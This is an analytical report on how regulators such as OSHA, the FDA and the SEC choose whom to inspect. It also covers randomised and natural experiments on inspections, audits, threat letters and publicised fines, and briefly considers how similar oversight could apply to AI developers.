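The AFL-CIO divides the number of workplaces under federal OSHA by the number of inspections federal OSHA makes in a year to estimate that the agency could inspect each workplace once every 191 years. The 2026 edition uses enforcement data from fiscal 2025, according to Safety+Health's *AFL-CIO and OSHA Commemorate Workers Memorial Day* (2026). If each of the 618 federal inspectors made 50 visits a year, for example, they would make 30,900 visits, and a gap of 191 years would imply about 5.9 million workplaces. The 618 excludes inspectors whom states employ under their own programmes, so the figure does not describe the whole country.

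The figure is a fair measure of OSHA's resources but a poor guide to any particular employer's chance of being inspected, because OSHA does not inspect workplaces in turn. The total includes visits after deaths and complaints, which involve a small minority of employers.

The AFL-CIO's average of one inspection per workplace every 191 years can be far from the risk a particular employer faces. It amounts to about 5.2 inspections a year for every 1,000 workplaces. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of those inspections go to the 10 workplaces in each 1,000 that have had a complaint or a bad accident. Each of the 10 would then have a 26% chance of a visit in a year, or roughly one visit every four years, while each of the other 990 would be inspected about once every 378 years. So the average greatly understates the risk for an employer whose workers complain and probably overstates it for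 one whose workers keep quiet. An employer who can discourage complaints therefore avoids most of OSHA's attention, which may be one reason inspectors talk to employees in private.

Over the 35 years of the AFL-CIO's reports, the number of establishments OSHA oversees has grown by 85% while its staffing has fallen by 26%, according to El Semanario (2026), so each employee now has about two and a half times as many to cover. There are now 5.0 inspectors per million workers, or one for every 200,000, which Georgetown University reports as the lowest ratio in at least 45 years.

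When OSHA launched a special programme on heat illness in 2022, it set a target for increasing inspections. It removed the target in April 2026, according to Sidley's *OSHA Schedules Public Hearings on Deregulatory Proposals*, but the programme continues for five years.

### Drug plants: a ranked list and a five-year mark

The fullest recent account of the FDA's drug inspections is *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

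FDA investigators visit drug plants for three main reasons. A preapproval inspection checks whether a plant can make a new product in the way its application describes. A for-cause inspection follows up a specific concern, such as a complaint or a report of a faulty product. In December 2022, for instance, the FDA began investigating an outbreak of infections from contaminated eye drops. Some patients died or lost vision, and the FDA's inspection found that the manufacturer had not followed procedures for keeping bacteria out. Surveillance inspections are programmed and cover plants whose drugs are already on sale.

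The first two kinds of inspection respond to events. For surveillance inspections, the FDA's drug centre lists every plant subject to inspection, at home and abroad, and uses a model to estimate how much danger each would pose to the public if it broke the rules. Under federal law, the agency must weigh a plant's compliance history, its recalls, the inherent risk of the drugs it makes and its inspection history. The centre asks the field office that employs the investigators how many inspections it can manage, then sends it a ranked list. Unlike OSHA's injury rates, this ranking accounts for harm that has not happened yet, so a plant with a clean record can still rank high if a mistake there would be especially dangerous.

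Besides using the risk ranking, the FDA tries not to leave any plant too long without a visit. Investigators therefore have to divide their time between the riskiest plants and those the agency has never inspected or has not inspected for five years. The pandemic made this conflict much worse. After the FDA paused most inspections in March 2020, the number of overdue plants rose, leaving fewer inspections for the plants that the model ranked as most dangerous.

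The conflict would exist even without a backlog. Visiting all 4,743 plants once every five years takes about 950 inspections a year. The FDA can accept reports from European regulators in place of its own inspections, and it used nearly 200 of them in fiscal 2023. At that rate, it would still have to make about 750 visits itself, or about 70% of the 1,065 inspections it made that year. Those 1,065 also had to include preapproval and for-cause visits. In fiscal 2024 the FDA planned shorter, less thorough inspections at some low-risk plants so that it could visit more higher-risk ones, and the share of planned surveillance visits going to higher-risk plants rose for the first time since the pandemic began.

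The 1,065 inspections, 621 of them abroad and 444 in the United States, were 36% fewer than in fiscal 2019. The fall was uneven:

| | Inspections, fiscal 2019 | Inspections, fiscal 2023 | Plants, January 2024 | 2023 inspections per 100 plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 694 | 444 | 1,980 | 22 |
| India | 305 | 212 | 592 | 36 |
| China | 167 | 90 | 487 | 18 |
| Germany | 69 | 20 | 195 | 10 |
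| All countries | 1,671 | 1,065 | 4,743 | 22 |

The rates are upper limits on the share of plants inspected, because the FDA may visit the same plant twice in a year. Germany's rate is low partly because the FDA has been able to rely on German inspectors' reports since 2017. No such agreement explains the rate for China, where the FDA made only 17 inspections in fiscal 2022. That is worrying because in 2008 contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, came from a Chinese plant that the FDA had never inspected.

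Inspections have also been easier on foreign plants than on domestic ones. The FDA has generally told foreign plants in advance and relied on them to supply an interpreter. In March 2022 the agency began a pilot in India and China to find out how much the advance notice matters. It gives some plants at least eight weeks' notice and others 72 hours or less, in some cases under an hour. By May 2024 it had started 142 of about 500 planned inspections, 110 of which were unannounced.

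Progress has been slow, partly because China introduced a new visa process and new espionage laws, and partly because the FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced visit for their safety, instead of the usual one. In the first phase in India, one unannounced team found that the plant had gone out of business. On two other visits, investigators found another country's regulator already there.

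Most agency records contain little information about detection, but this pilot could provide some. If short-notice visits find many more faults than announced visits to similar plants, the difference would roughly indicate how much a plant can clean up or hide in eight weeks. The second investigator complicates the comparison, since two people may find more faults than one person would, whether or not the plant expected them. FDA officials expect the full evaluation to take several years.

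### Why the FDA cannot simply inspect more

FDA officials attribute the lower totals partly to a shortage of investigators. The main pool, based in the United States, has about 230 posts, and its vacancy rate rose from 9% in November 2021 to 16% in June 2024. Including specialists in foreign inspection and staff posted abroad, the FDA had about 216 investigators in mid-2024. Divided among them, the fiscal 2023 total comes to about five drug inspections each.

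Each inspection involves travel, days or weeks on site and a long report, which helps explain the figure of five a year. Investigators spend between 25% and 75% of their time travelling, according to their job descriptions. Officials told GAO that one investigator left home on a Thursday and spent 41 hours in transit to reach China for a Monday inspection. The offices in India and China were meant to reduce these journeys, but in June 2024 four of the seven investigator posts in India and seven of the nine in China were vacant, which left two resident investigators for 487 Chinese plants.

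Hiring has not solved the problem, because the FDA hired 105 investigators into the main pool between October 2021 and June 2024 and lost the same number. Of those who left, 61% took other jobs within the FDA, often at equal or higher pay and with less travel.

New investigators cannot fully replace those who left. An investigator typically needs two to three years' experience before inspecting foreign plants alone, and 36% of the main pool lacked it. About 63% of investigators had joined within the past five years. Experienced investigators also complete fewer inspections while they train new ones, so hiring many people at once can temporarily reduce the total. Any new inspectorate would face the same difficulty in its first years and would have no experienced investigators to train its recruits.

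GAO found that the FDA had plans to improve pay and training but none that dealt fully with travel, workload and work-life balance. Officials had discussed temporarily moving some investigators into jobs without travel, or cutting the weeks each spends abroad. They did neither because this would have reduced the number of inspections in the short run. But the workload needed to maintain that number also drives investigators to leave, so fewer remain to do later inspections. GAO pointed out that departures were already causing the FDA to miss its goals.

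There is little evidence of improvement since then. In March 2026 the FDA told GAO that it was hiring to fill vacancies and looking for ways to reduce individual investigators' workloads. GAO still lists its recommendation as open.

### Investment advisers: warning signs and long gaps

The SEC's Division of Examinations oversees more than 34,000 firms and other bodies, from stock exchanges to brokers (SEC, 2026). The largest group it examines directly is investment advisers, who manage other people's money and number more than 16,300.

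The SEC considers several factors when choosing which firms to examine, but it publishes no strict order of priority like OSHA's and no ranking of every adviser. Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC Publishes Examinations Risk Alert* (2023) lists what makes staff more likely to choose a firm: problems in earlier examinations, complaints and tips, a complex business, access to clients' assets, a change of owners or leaders, recent registration, or a long time since the last examination. The SEC's examination handbook of October 2026 adds news reports. For fiscal 2026, the agency gave priority to advisers it had never examined or that had recently registered, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC 2026 regulatory focus*.

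These criteria serve different purposes. Picking firms with a bad record resembles Harrington's scheme. Picking firms that have gone years without a visit works more like the FDA's five-year mark, because advisers can't assume that a clean record will keep examiners away for good. With a fixed number of examiners, more visits of one kind mean fewer of the other. The SEC gives no weights for the criteria, so an adviser can tell that a complaint raises its chance of a visit but not by how much.

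Each year the SEC also publishes the subjects that most concern it. This is a much weaker version of the announced crackdowns in Lazear's model. The list for fiscal 2027 covers a large part of the agency's work, and the SEC adds that examiners may look at anything else. An adviser can learn from the list what an examiner would probably ask about, but very little about whether an examiner will come.

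An investment adviser who wants to know the odds of being examined would have to read the SEC's budget request to Congress. Bureaucracy Times' *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds* (2026), a blog post, extracted the figures. The SEC examined 14% to 16% of advisers a year from fiscal 2020 to 2024 and 13% in fiscal 2025. It expects to examine 9% in fiscal 2026 and 11% in fiscal 2027. These percentages include visits that follow a tip and examinations of limited scope, so the share who get a full routine examination must be lower.

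An average adviser could expect a visit about once every seven years before the cuts, and can expect one about once every eleven years at the 9% rate. Even if examiners caught every violation and the SEC punished all of them, under Becker's condition the penalty would have to be more than eleven times the gain to deter an adviser with an average chance of a visit, up from a little under seven times before the cuts.

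Staff losses explain part of the fall. GAO's *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026) found that 871 people, about 18% of the workforce, left the SEC in fiscal 2025, most of them through voluntary departure programs that followed the new administration's orders to shrink the government. The Division of Examinations lost 150 of its 1,079 people, or 14%. The SEC could replace few of them because of a hiring freeze that began in fiscal 2024. An SEC spokesperson told Bloomberg (2026) that the agency had the staff it needed and that the departures had created openings for new talent.

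The share of advisers examined falls by nearly a third between fiscal 2025 and 2026, but the division's staffing falls by only about 12%, from 1,066 to 942 full-time equivalents. The budget request does not explain the difference. The federal shutdown of October and November 2025 fell in fiscal 2026 and may account for some of it. Lost experience may account for more, since employees with 20 or more years at the SEC were disproportionately likely to take the voluntary exits. Of 61 employees whom GAO interviewed across the agency, 33 said that those leaving had taken unique knowledge or specialist expertise with them. GAO did not choose these employees to represent the whole staff, but their accounts match what happened at the FDA, where a less experienced workforce also completed fewer inspections.

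A quick recovery is unlikely, because the SEC asked for $468.5 million for examinations in fiscal 2027, slightly less than in 2026. Jessica Magee, a lawyer interviewed in Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026), expected that newly registered advisers could wait longer for their first review. The SEC had said it would give these firms priority. In the model of what firms learn from silence, the delay would also do the most damage among them, because a new adviser has little other evidence of how active the examiners are.

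As recently as 2023, the SEC still examined about 15% of investment advisers a year, even though their number had grown by 13% in three years, to more than 15,000, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC staff provides guidance on investment adviser examinations*.

SEC examinations require less travel than FDA inspections. WilmerHale's *New Handbook, Familiar Playbook* (2026) describes the stages: staff announce the examination, request documents, interview people, visit the premises, hold a closing conference and send a letter listing any deficiencies. They can hold interviews by video. Working remotely spares them the travel that wears out FDA drug investigators, but examiners who stay in their own office depend more on what the firm chooses to send. The handbook also calls for staff to be collaborative rather than adversarial, which may make honest advisers more forthcoming but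 is probably less useful against dishonest ones.

### A legal minimum for company filings

The SEC also checks the financial reports of public companies, but has much less choice about how often. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires it to review each company's filings at least once every three years, whereas an adviser may go a decade without an examination.

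Like the legal minimum for mine inspections, the requirement to review each company's filings once every three years solves the commitment problem, but it does not determine how carefully SEC staff read them. The division that reviews filings lost 14% of its staff in fiscal 2025, and one SEC supervisor told GAO that their manager had cut the team's goals for disclosure reviews by 20% because of the departures. If such cuts continue, the easiest way for the SEC to stay within the law is to read less of each company's filings. The detection rate would then fall, but the official figures would show no change because the SEC would still review each company every three years.

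### What an inspection count leaves out

The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, continuing a decline, and obtained about $1.1 billion in monetary relief. According to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), the leaders of its enforcement division say that they do not measure success by case counts or dollar amounts. That view is convenient for them after a decline, but the objection to counting cases is sound, because a count leaves out results such as the money advisers return to clients after an examiner notices an overcharge. According to Bureaucracy Times, the SEC reported in June 2026 that examinations often led to such refunds.

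The share of inspections that find serious problems can be just as misleading. In fiscal 2021 the FDA gave 30% of its drug inspections the most serious of its three classifications, compared with 13% in fiscal 2019. The increase does not necessarily mean that drug plants had become worse, because the FDA made only 365 inspections in fiscal 2021, and for-cause visits to plants it already had reason to suspect outnumbered routine ones. The number of inspections with the worst result fell by about half, from roughly 217 to 110.

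Inspection totals also include inspections that miss violations. The SEC's examinations of Bernard Madoff's firm, for example, counted toward its total even though they failed to uncover his fraud.

Successful deterrence leaves almost no trace in these records. If an employer puts a guard on a machine because OSHA fined a competitor, and no inspector visits, OSHA records nothing. If an inspector does visit, OSHA records an inspection with no violation, and its targeting looks worse than if the employer had left the machine unguarded. An agency that judges a programme by violations per visit, as OSHA did with Site-Specific Targeting, can therefore end up directing inspections towards employers whom the threat of inspection has not deterred.

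Following the same workplaces over time does not solve the problem, because some of them are on the list through bad luck. A workshop with 20 employees that normally has one serious injury every two years has an average DART rate of 2.5. If it happens to have two injuries in 2023, its rate jumps to 10 and OSHA may pick it. Its rate will probably fall in the following years even without an inspection, but if there is one, the improvement will look like the inspector's work. To measure how much the inspection contributed, OSHA would need to compare the workshop with similar ones that had the same bad year and no inspection.

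## Randomised trials of inspections and audits

Choosing which sites to inspect at random is the surest way to compare inspected and uninspected sites fairly. Economists have persuaded some agencies to do this and found others that already did. Five of the resulting trials cover workplaces in California, importers in Norway, taxpayers in Denmark and, in two separate experiments, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

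### Why chance should pick the sites

An agency that targets its inspections well visits dangerous sites, which can make the inspections look useless or even harmful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 factories are dangerous and have 10 injuries a year each, while the other 900 have 2 each. The agency inspects 50 of the dangerous factories, and each inspection prevents a fifth of the injuries there. The inspected factories then average 8 injuries a year and the rest about 2.4, so simply comparing the two groups would make inspection appear to more than triple injuries.

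If the agency draws its 50 factories at random instead, about 5 will be dangerous and 45 safe. Without inspections, the chosen factories and the rest would both average 2.8 injuries. With inspections, the chosen factories average 2.24, which is 20% lower than the rest and matches the true effect.

Statisticians can match inspected and uninspected factories on size, industry and past record, but this only removes recorded differences. An inspector who visits because of a rumour about the new manager is using information that no dataset contains. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, calls this the fundamental problem of the field: enforcement is usually a response to how firms behave, so it is hard to tell which caused which.

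Randomised trials measure the effect of a visit at a typical site on the list, but officials normally choose sites for a reason. If they choose well, a trial will understate the value of their ordinary visits.

### Californian workplaces

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of the workplaces it inspected at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. The inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs (Levine, 2012, testimony to Congress). The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

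Since costs fell by more than injuries did, the average injury at an inspected firm must have cost about 19% less. Inspections may be especially good at preventing severe injuries. But a few very expensive claims may also have fallen in the comparison group by chance, so the 26% fall in costs is probably a less reliable estimate than the 9% fall in injuries. A sample of 818 workplaces could also miss a small loss of jobs.

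Levine also told Congress that these inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. That figure is harder to accept, because it depends on inspections elsewhere working as well as those in the study. Each firm studied had a single plant, according to Harvard's 2012 summary. A company with fifty plants may already employ safety specialists and have less to learn from an inspector, but it might also apply what it learned at one plant to the other 49.

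The uninspected employers also knew that Cal/OSHA might visit them. The 9% is therefore the effect of an actual visit, on top of whatever the threat of one had already achieved. If news of an inspection led neighbouring firms to guard their machines too, the comparison group also became safer and the study understated the benefit. (The same three researchers have also studied the lottery within federal OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting, which Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes.)

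### Extra inspections in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment, run with the board, that doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The board could not choose which plants in the group got the extra visits. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of public policy, the board's usual teams of an environmental engineer and a scientist made these visits.

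The plants complied only slightly more than before. Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect to poor targeting. When officials chose which plants to inspect, half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those they expected to be the dirtiest could get ten. The random visits were less likely to reach an extreme polluter. In a working paper on the same trial, Duflo and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the treatment group as in the comparison group.

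The board's penalties help to explain why so little changed. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a separate study of plants under the same board, linked 8,627 inspections to the action the board took afterwards. Fewer than 10% of the board's responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the power when a plant emitted less than 1.5 times the legal limit, compared with more than 70% when it emitted over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit could therefore expect little more than a letter or a citation, and inspecting it twice as often only doubled its chance of a penalty it could tolerate.

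Duflo and colleagues estimated the value of officials' judgement by fitting a model of how the board picks plants to inspect and how plants respond. In the model's simulations, inspections that officials assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure is less certain than the trial's own result because it depends on the model being roughly right. The researchers also found that the board had poor information about which plants were polluting, so officials' choices, though much better than random selection, could still be improved a lot.

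This is consistent with the Californian result. Cal/OSHA's visits were random too, but an employer may be able to prevent many injuries cheaply once an inspector points out the hazards. Cleaning up a textile mill's waste water costs money every day, and a manager is unlikely to pay for it without expecting a serious penalty.

### Norwegian importers: visits, forms and a letter

In 2007 Norway's environmental agency began to enforce rules on hazardous substances in imported goods, which it had hardly policed before. It used customs records to identify about 2,000 firms that imported products such as toys and electronics from Asia. The agency knew little about how well these firms complied, so it chose which ones to audit at random, with a higher chance of selection for groups of firms likely to do the most harm.

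The data to the end of 2010 cover 534 audits. In 114 of them, an official visited the firm and filled in a form about its products, waste handling and knowledge of the rules. In the other 420, the firm filled in the same form and posted it back. The visits found violations at 54% of firms, compared with 30% for the self-audits.

Because firms were picked for visits at random, the two groups should have contained about the same proportion of violators. The self-audits therefore detected at most 56% of violators, and probably fewer, since visiting officials must also have missed some violations. Telle interprets the gap as evasion but notes that some firms may not have known the rules.

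The agency also re-audited many firms the following year and compared them with firms it had not audited before:

| Audit in the previous year | Firms with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Self-audit | about 29% |
| On-site visit | about 13% |

These effects are large, but most of the trial's audits were self-audits, and a firm that has filled in the form once may have learned which answers avoid trouble. The effect was almost the same when Telle adjusted for the type of the later audit, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out such learning.

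A self-audit found 56% as many violators as a visit and reduced later violations by about 43% as much. But self-audits are cheap, and if one cost the agency a third as much as a visit, the same budget would find more violators and prevent more violations. The results therefore don't quite support Telle's warning that a shift towards self-reporting could be devastating for compliance. Self-audits would still be a bad use of the budget if firms mainly hid their worst violations, but the agency did not record how serious any violation was.

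Before the audits began, the agency also wrote to randomly chosen importers, telling them that it would audit more firms and reminding them that serious violations could be reported to the police. There is no sign that the letter deterred anyone. Auditors later found violations at 41% of the firms that got it and 33% of those that did not. This difference could easily be due to chance, and it shrank to 2 percentage points when Telle adjusted for the year and the type of firm.

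Telle's explanation is that the agency normally answers a first violation with a warning and a deadline, and punishes only firms that ignore the warning. A firm that expects this has little reason to comply until it gets caught, so an audit changes its behaviour and a letter does not. In Harrington's model of leverage, firms that have not yet been caught would be a lightly watched group with a fine of zero.

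Other explanations are possible. The letter did not say how likely an audit was, and the true chance was low, since the agency planned only about 50 audits a year for 2,000 firms. Some managers may never have read the letter. The audits may also have worked mainly by teaching importers about rules that nobody had enforced before, in which case fear of punishment had little to do with the improvement.

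### Danish taxpayers: threats and independent data

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a Danish trial of much stronger letters, though they went to individual taxpayers rather than firms. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 people and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent threat-of-audit letters to randomly chosen people in both halves. According to Telle, the letters put the chance of an audit at 50% or 100%.

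The audits showed that evasion depended heavily on who reported the income. Employers, banks and other third parties reported 95% of all income to the authority. The 2010 version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* put the evasion rate at 0.3% for this income and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. These figures imply that people evaded tax on about 2% of all income, and that nearly nine-tenths of the evasion was in the 5% that third parties did not report. According to NBER's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, the researchers concluded that Denmark's low evasion has more to do with third-party reporting than with any moral reluctance to cheat.

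Kleven and colleagues (2010) found that both the audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income, and that letters stating a higher chance of an audit had a larger effect. The threat of an audit can have little effect on whether people declare a salary that their employer has already reported, because the authority will notice if it is missing even without an audit. The threat matters for cash income because an audit may be the only way to detect cash income that people leave out.

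Whether these effects seem large depends on whether they are compared with total income or with self-reported income. Kleven and colleagues describe the effect of a past audit on self-reported income as substantial, while Telle calls it very modest, at about 1% of income. Both may be right, because if self-reported income is about 5% of the total, a rise worth 1% of all income would equal a fifth of the self-reported part.

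The Danish letters worked and the Norwegian one did not, perhaps because the Danish letters stated a very high probability of an audit. Another possible reason is that Danish taxpayers have to pay the tax on any undeclared income that is found, whereas Norwegian importers could expect a warning. An agency short of inspectors can't truthfully promise to visit half of all firms, and a letter stating a 2% chance of inspection might reassure more managers than it frightens.

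A threat letter can backfire. In an earlier trial in Minnesota, Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian (2001) found that after high-income taxpayers received a letter announcing a higher chance of an audit, they reported sharply lower tax liabilities relative to a comparison group.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Regulators often get independent data from private auditors, but the audited firm usually hires and pays the auditor. Gujarat adopted such a system in 1996, after its High Court concluded that inspections alone were failing. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons and sent a report to the Pollution Control Board.

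The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while measuring emissions properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, would have cost an auditor roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

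The audit trial by Duflo and colleagues covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants followed new rules, and the other 240 kept the old ones:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant hires one | Researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated price | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
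| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Another team repeats a random 20% of readings, without notice |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The changes were meant to support each other. Random assignment prevents a plant from shopping around for a lenient auditor or dismissing a strict one. But if the plant still pays, it can pay less for an unfavourable report, so someone else has to pay the auditor. The fee also has to cover the cost of taking the measurements, but an auditor could keep a higher fee and still invent the readings. Repeating some of the readings, which the researchers call backchecking, makes inventing them risky. The bonus gives auditors a direct financial reason to be accurate.

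Backchecks at plants under the old rules showed that the auditors' reports had been unreliable. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, while the backchecks found 59% over it. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, but the backchecks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

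The new rules reduced this kind of false reporting by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The new rules also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The estimate is imprecise, and a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, though, since those plants had long records of violations.

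The proportion of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The extra inspections also raised compliance only slightly. Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which were most likely to lose their power supply if the board learned how much they polluted. Accurate information seems to have deterred the plants that the board was prepared to punish severely and to have had little effect on the rest.

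The trial tested the four changes as a package, so the results cannot show how much each contributed, but there is some indirect evidence. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate. Near the end of the trial, auditors whose work at a plant under the old rules had recently been backchecked also began to report more accurately at such plants. Backchecks may therefore help even where plants still choose and pay their auditors, although the researchers call this evidence tentative and expected backchecks alone to have a weak effect.

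The researchers estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300, but warn that these numbers are far from definitive. Two years may also be too short to judge the reform. The people who repeat the measurements could eventually collude with the auditors, and the system would then need another layer of checks.

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie, which supported the research, reports that the regulator's revised scheme cited the trial. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August that also require random assignment. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause lets auditors take on work that a project's owner assigns to them. If owners can choose or pay their auditors under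 these rules, much of the old conflict of interest will return.

### Trials with only a few large firms

An overseer of AI deployers could run trials like these. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the violation rates without and with an inspection, the number of firms needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 41% to 26%, as in Norway, requires about 150 firms per group. The 190 inspections of deployers in the earlier example would be enough, provided the overseer also measured violations at a similar number of firms it had not inspected.

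Such a trial would mainly measure specific deterrence, whereas an overseer of deployers would rely mostly on general deterrence. The Danish and Norwegian trials used letters to test the effect of a threat on people and firms that no auditor had visited, but none of the five trials tested whether punishing one firm changes how others behave. To find out, an overseer could increase inspections and penalties in randomly chosen industries or regions and then survey the firms there that it had not inspected.

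An overseer of ten frontier developers would learn little by inspecting five and leaving five alone. At the Norwegian rates it would expect about two violators in one group and one in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. Leaving five alone might also be dangerous. Nuclear plants, which are also few, large and hazardous, present a similar problem. Feinstein (1989), which Telle cites, found no sign that American safety inspections reduced later violations at these plants. Without random assignment, it is hard to tell whether the inspections were ineffective or inspectors spent more time at the worse plants.

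Backchecks need far fewer firms, because they test individual readings. Those in Gujarat compared readings for about seven pollutants per plant. If auditors verified 50 claims about how each of ten AI developers tests and secures its models, a second team could recheck a random fifth of the claims and have 100 comparisons in the first year. This would show how often the first auditors were wrong, provided the second team was competent and had the same access.

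Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy in AI oversight. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the trial, and more wanted to take part than the researchers needed. An overseer of frontier AI would have far fewer firms to choose from, and some might already do paid work for the developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to get to know a client, as in finance. A longer assignment would give the auditor time to learn how a developer's systems work, but also more time to become friendly with the developer.

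## Natural experiments on stronger, weaker and more visible enforcement

Agencies are unlikely to fine companies at random, so economists who want to know how one firm's fine affects other firms look for natural experiments, in which chance or bureaucratic habit has a similar effect. For example, a regulator's office may happen to be near some firms and far from others, or a rule may treat two nearly identical cases differently. Such studies can cover hundreds or thousands of firms over many years, and several measure general deterrence, which the trials hardly examined. Each study assumes that whatever made enforcement differ is otherwise unrelated to how firms behave, and that assumption is much safer in some studies than in others.

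### Publicising a fine

In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the threshold to measure how this publicity affected other employers.

An employer with a $41,000 fine is probably no worse than one with a $39,000 fine. A slightly stricter inspector, or one more item on the checklist, could easily explain the difference. But the first employer is much more likely to appear in the newspaper. If workplaces near the first employer then have fewer violations than workplaces near the second, publicity is the likely reason. This method, which economists call regression discontinuity, allows for any gradual relationship between the size of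 a fine and later violations, and tests for a sudden change at the threshold.

The regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points. According to Johnson's online appendix, a fine above the threshold led to 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km. Since the threshold changed whether there was a press release in only about a quarter of cases, the effect of a release itself must be about four times as large:

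$$\frac{0.40}{0.24} \approx 1.7 \text{ fewer violations per inspection}$$

The effect was smaller over wider areas but did not disappear:

| Distance from the publicised workplace | Fewer violations per inspection | Average without the publicity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 1.68 | 2.3 | 73% |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 | 2.3 | 37% |
| Within 25 km | 0.81 | 2.2 | 37% |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 | 2.2 | 30% |

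Johnson followed these workplaces for three years and found no clear sign that the effect was fading. But the estimates are imprecise. The margin of error for the 5 km figure runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and the upper end is more than the workplaces had at the start.

The method would fail if inspectors raised fines above the threshold for employers they disliked, or if employers negotiated their fines below it. OSHA did not announce the threshold, which makes negotiation unlikely, and in an earlier draft Johnson (2017) found no unusual bunching of fines on either side. Violations did not jump at arbitrary thresholds set at other amounts. Before 2009, a fine above $40,000 reduced nearby violations in New England and the Southeast, where OSHA's offices already used that threshold, but not in the rest of the country, a pattern that is hard to explain without publicity.

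Because OSHA records violations only where it inspects, publicity could also distort the data. If publicity prevents accidents at the most dangerous workplaces, inspectors will go there less often, and the workplaces they do visit will make the average look safer than it is. Johnson therefore repeated the analysis with programmed inspections only and got similar results.

Johnson's best-known estimate is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* gives the figures behind it. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA made about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 km, and these found 30% fewer violations. An earlier study found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. Multiplying 311 by 30/48 gives 194, and rounding may explain the difference from 210. Given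 the margin of error in the 50 km estimate alone, the number could be anywhere from about 50 to 370 inspections.

The comparison also assumes that an ordinary inspection has no effect on neighbouring employers, which makes press releases look better. On the other hand, it ignores improvements at workplaces that OSHA never inspected. Press releases cannot replace inspections, because OSHA has nothing to publicise without an inspection and a large fine.

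The evidence on injuries is weaker. In the 2017 draft, groups of workplaces near an employer just above the threshold had 47% fewer inspections prompted by deaths or serious accidents. But the threshold determined whether there was a press release in only about one case in four. If those press releases caused the whole drop, each would have prevented nearly twice as many accidents as usually happened, which is impossible. Publicity may well have reduced injuries, but the true effect must be smaller than this estimate.

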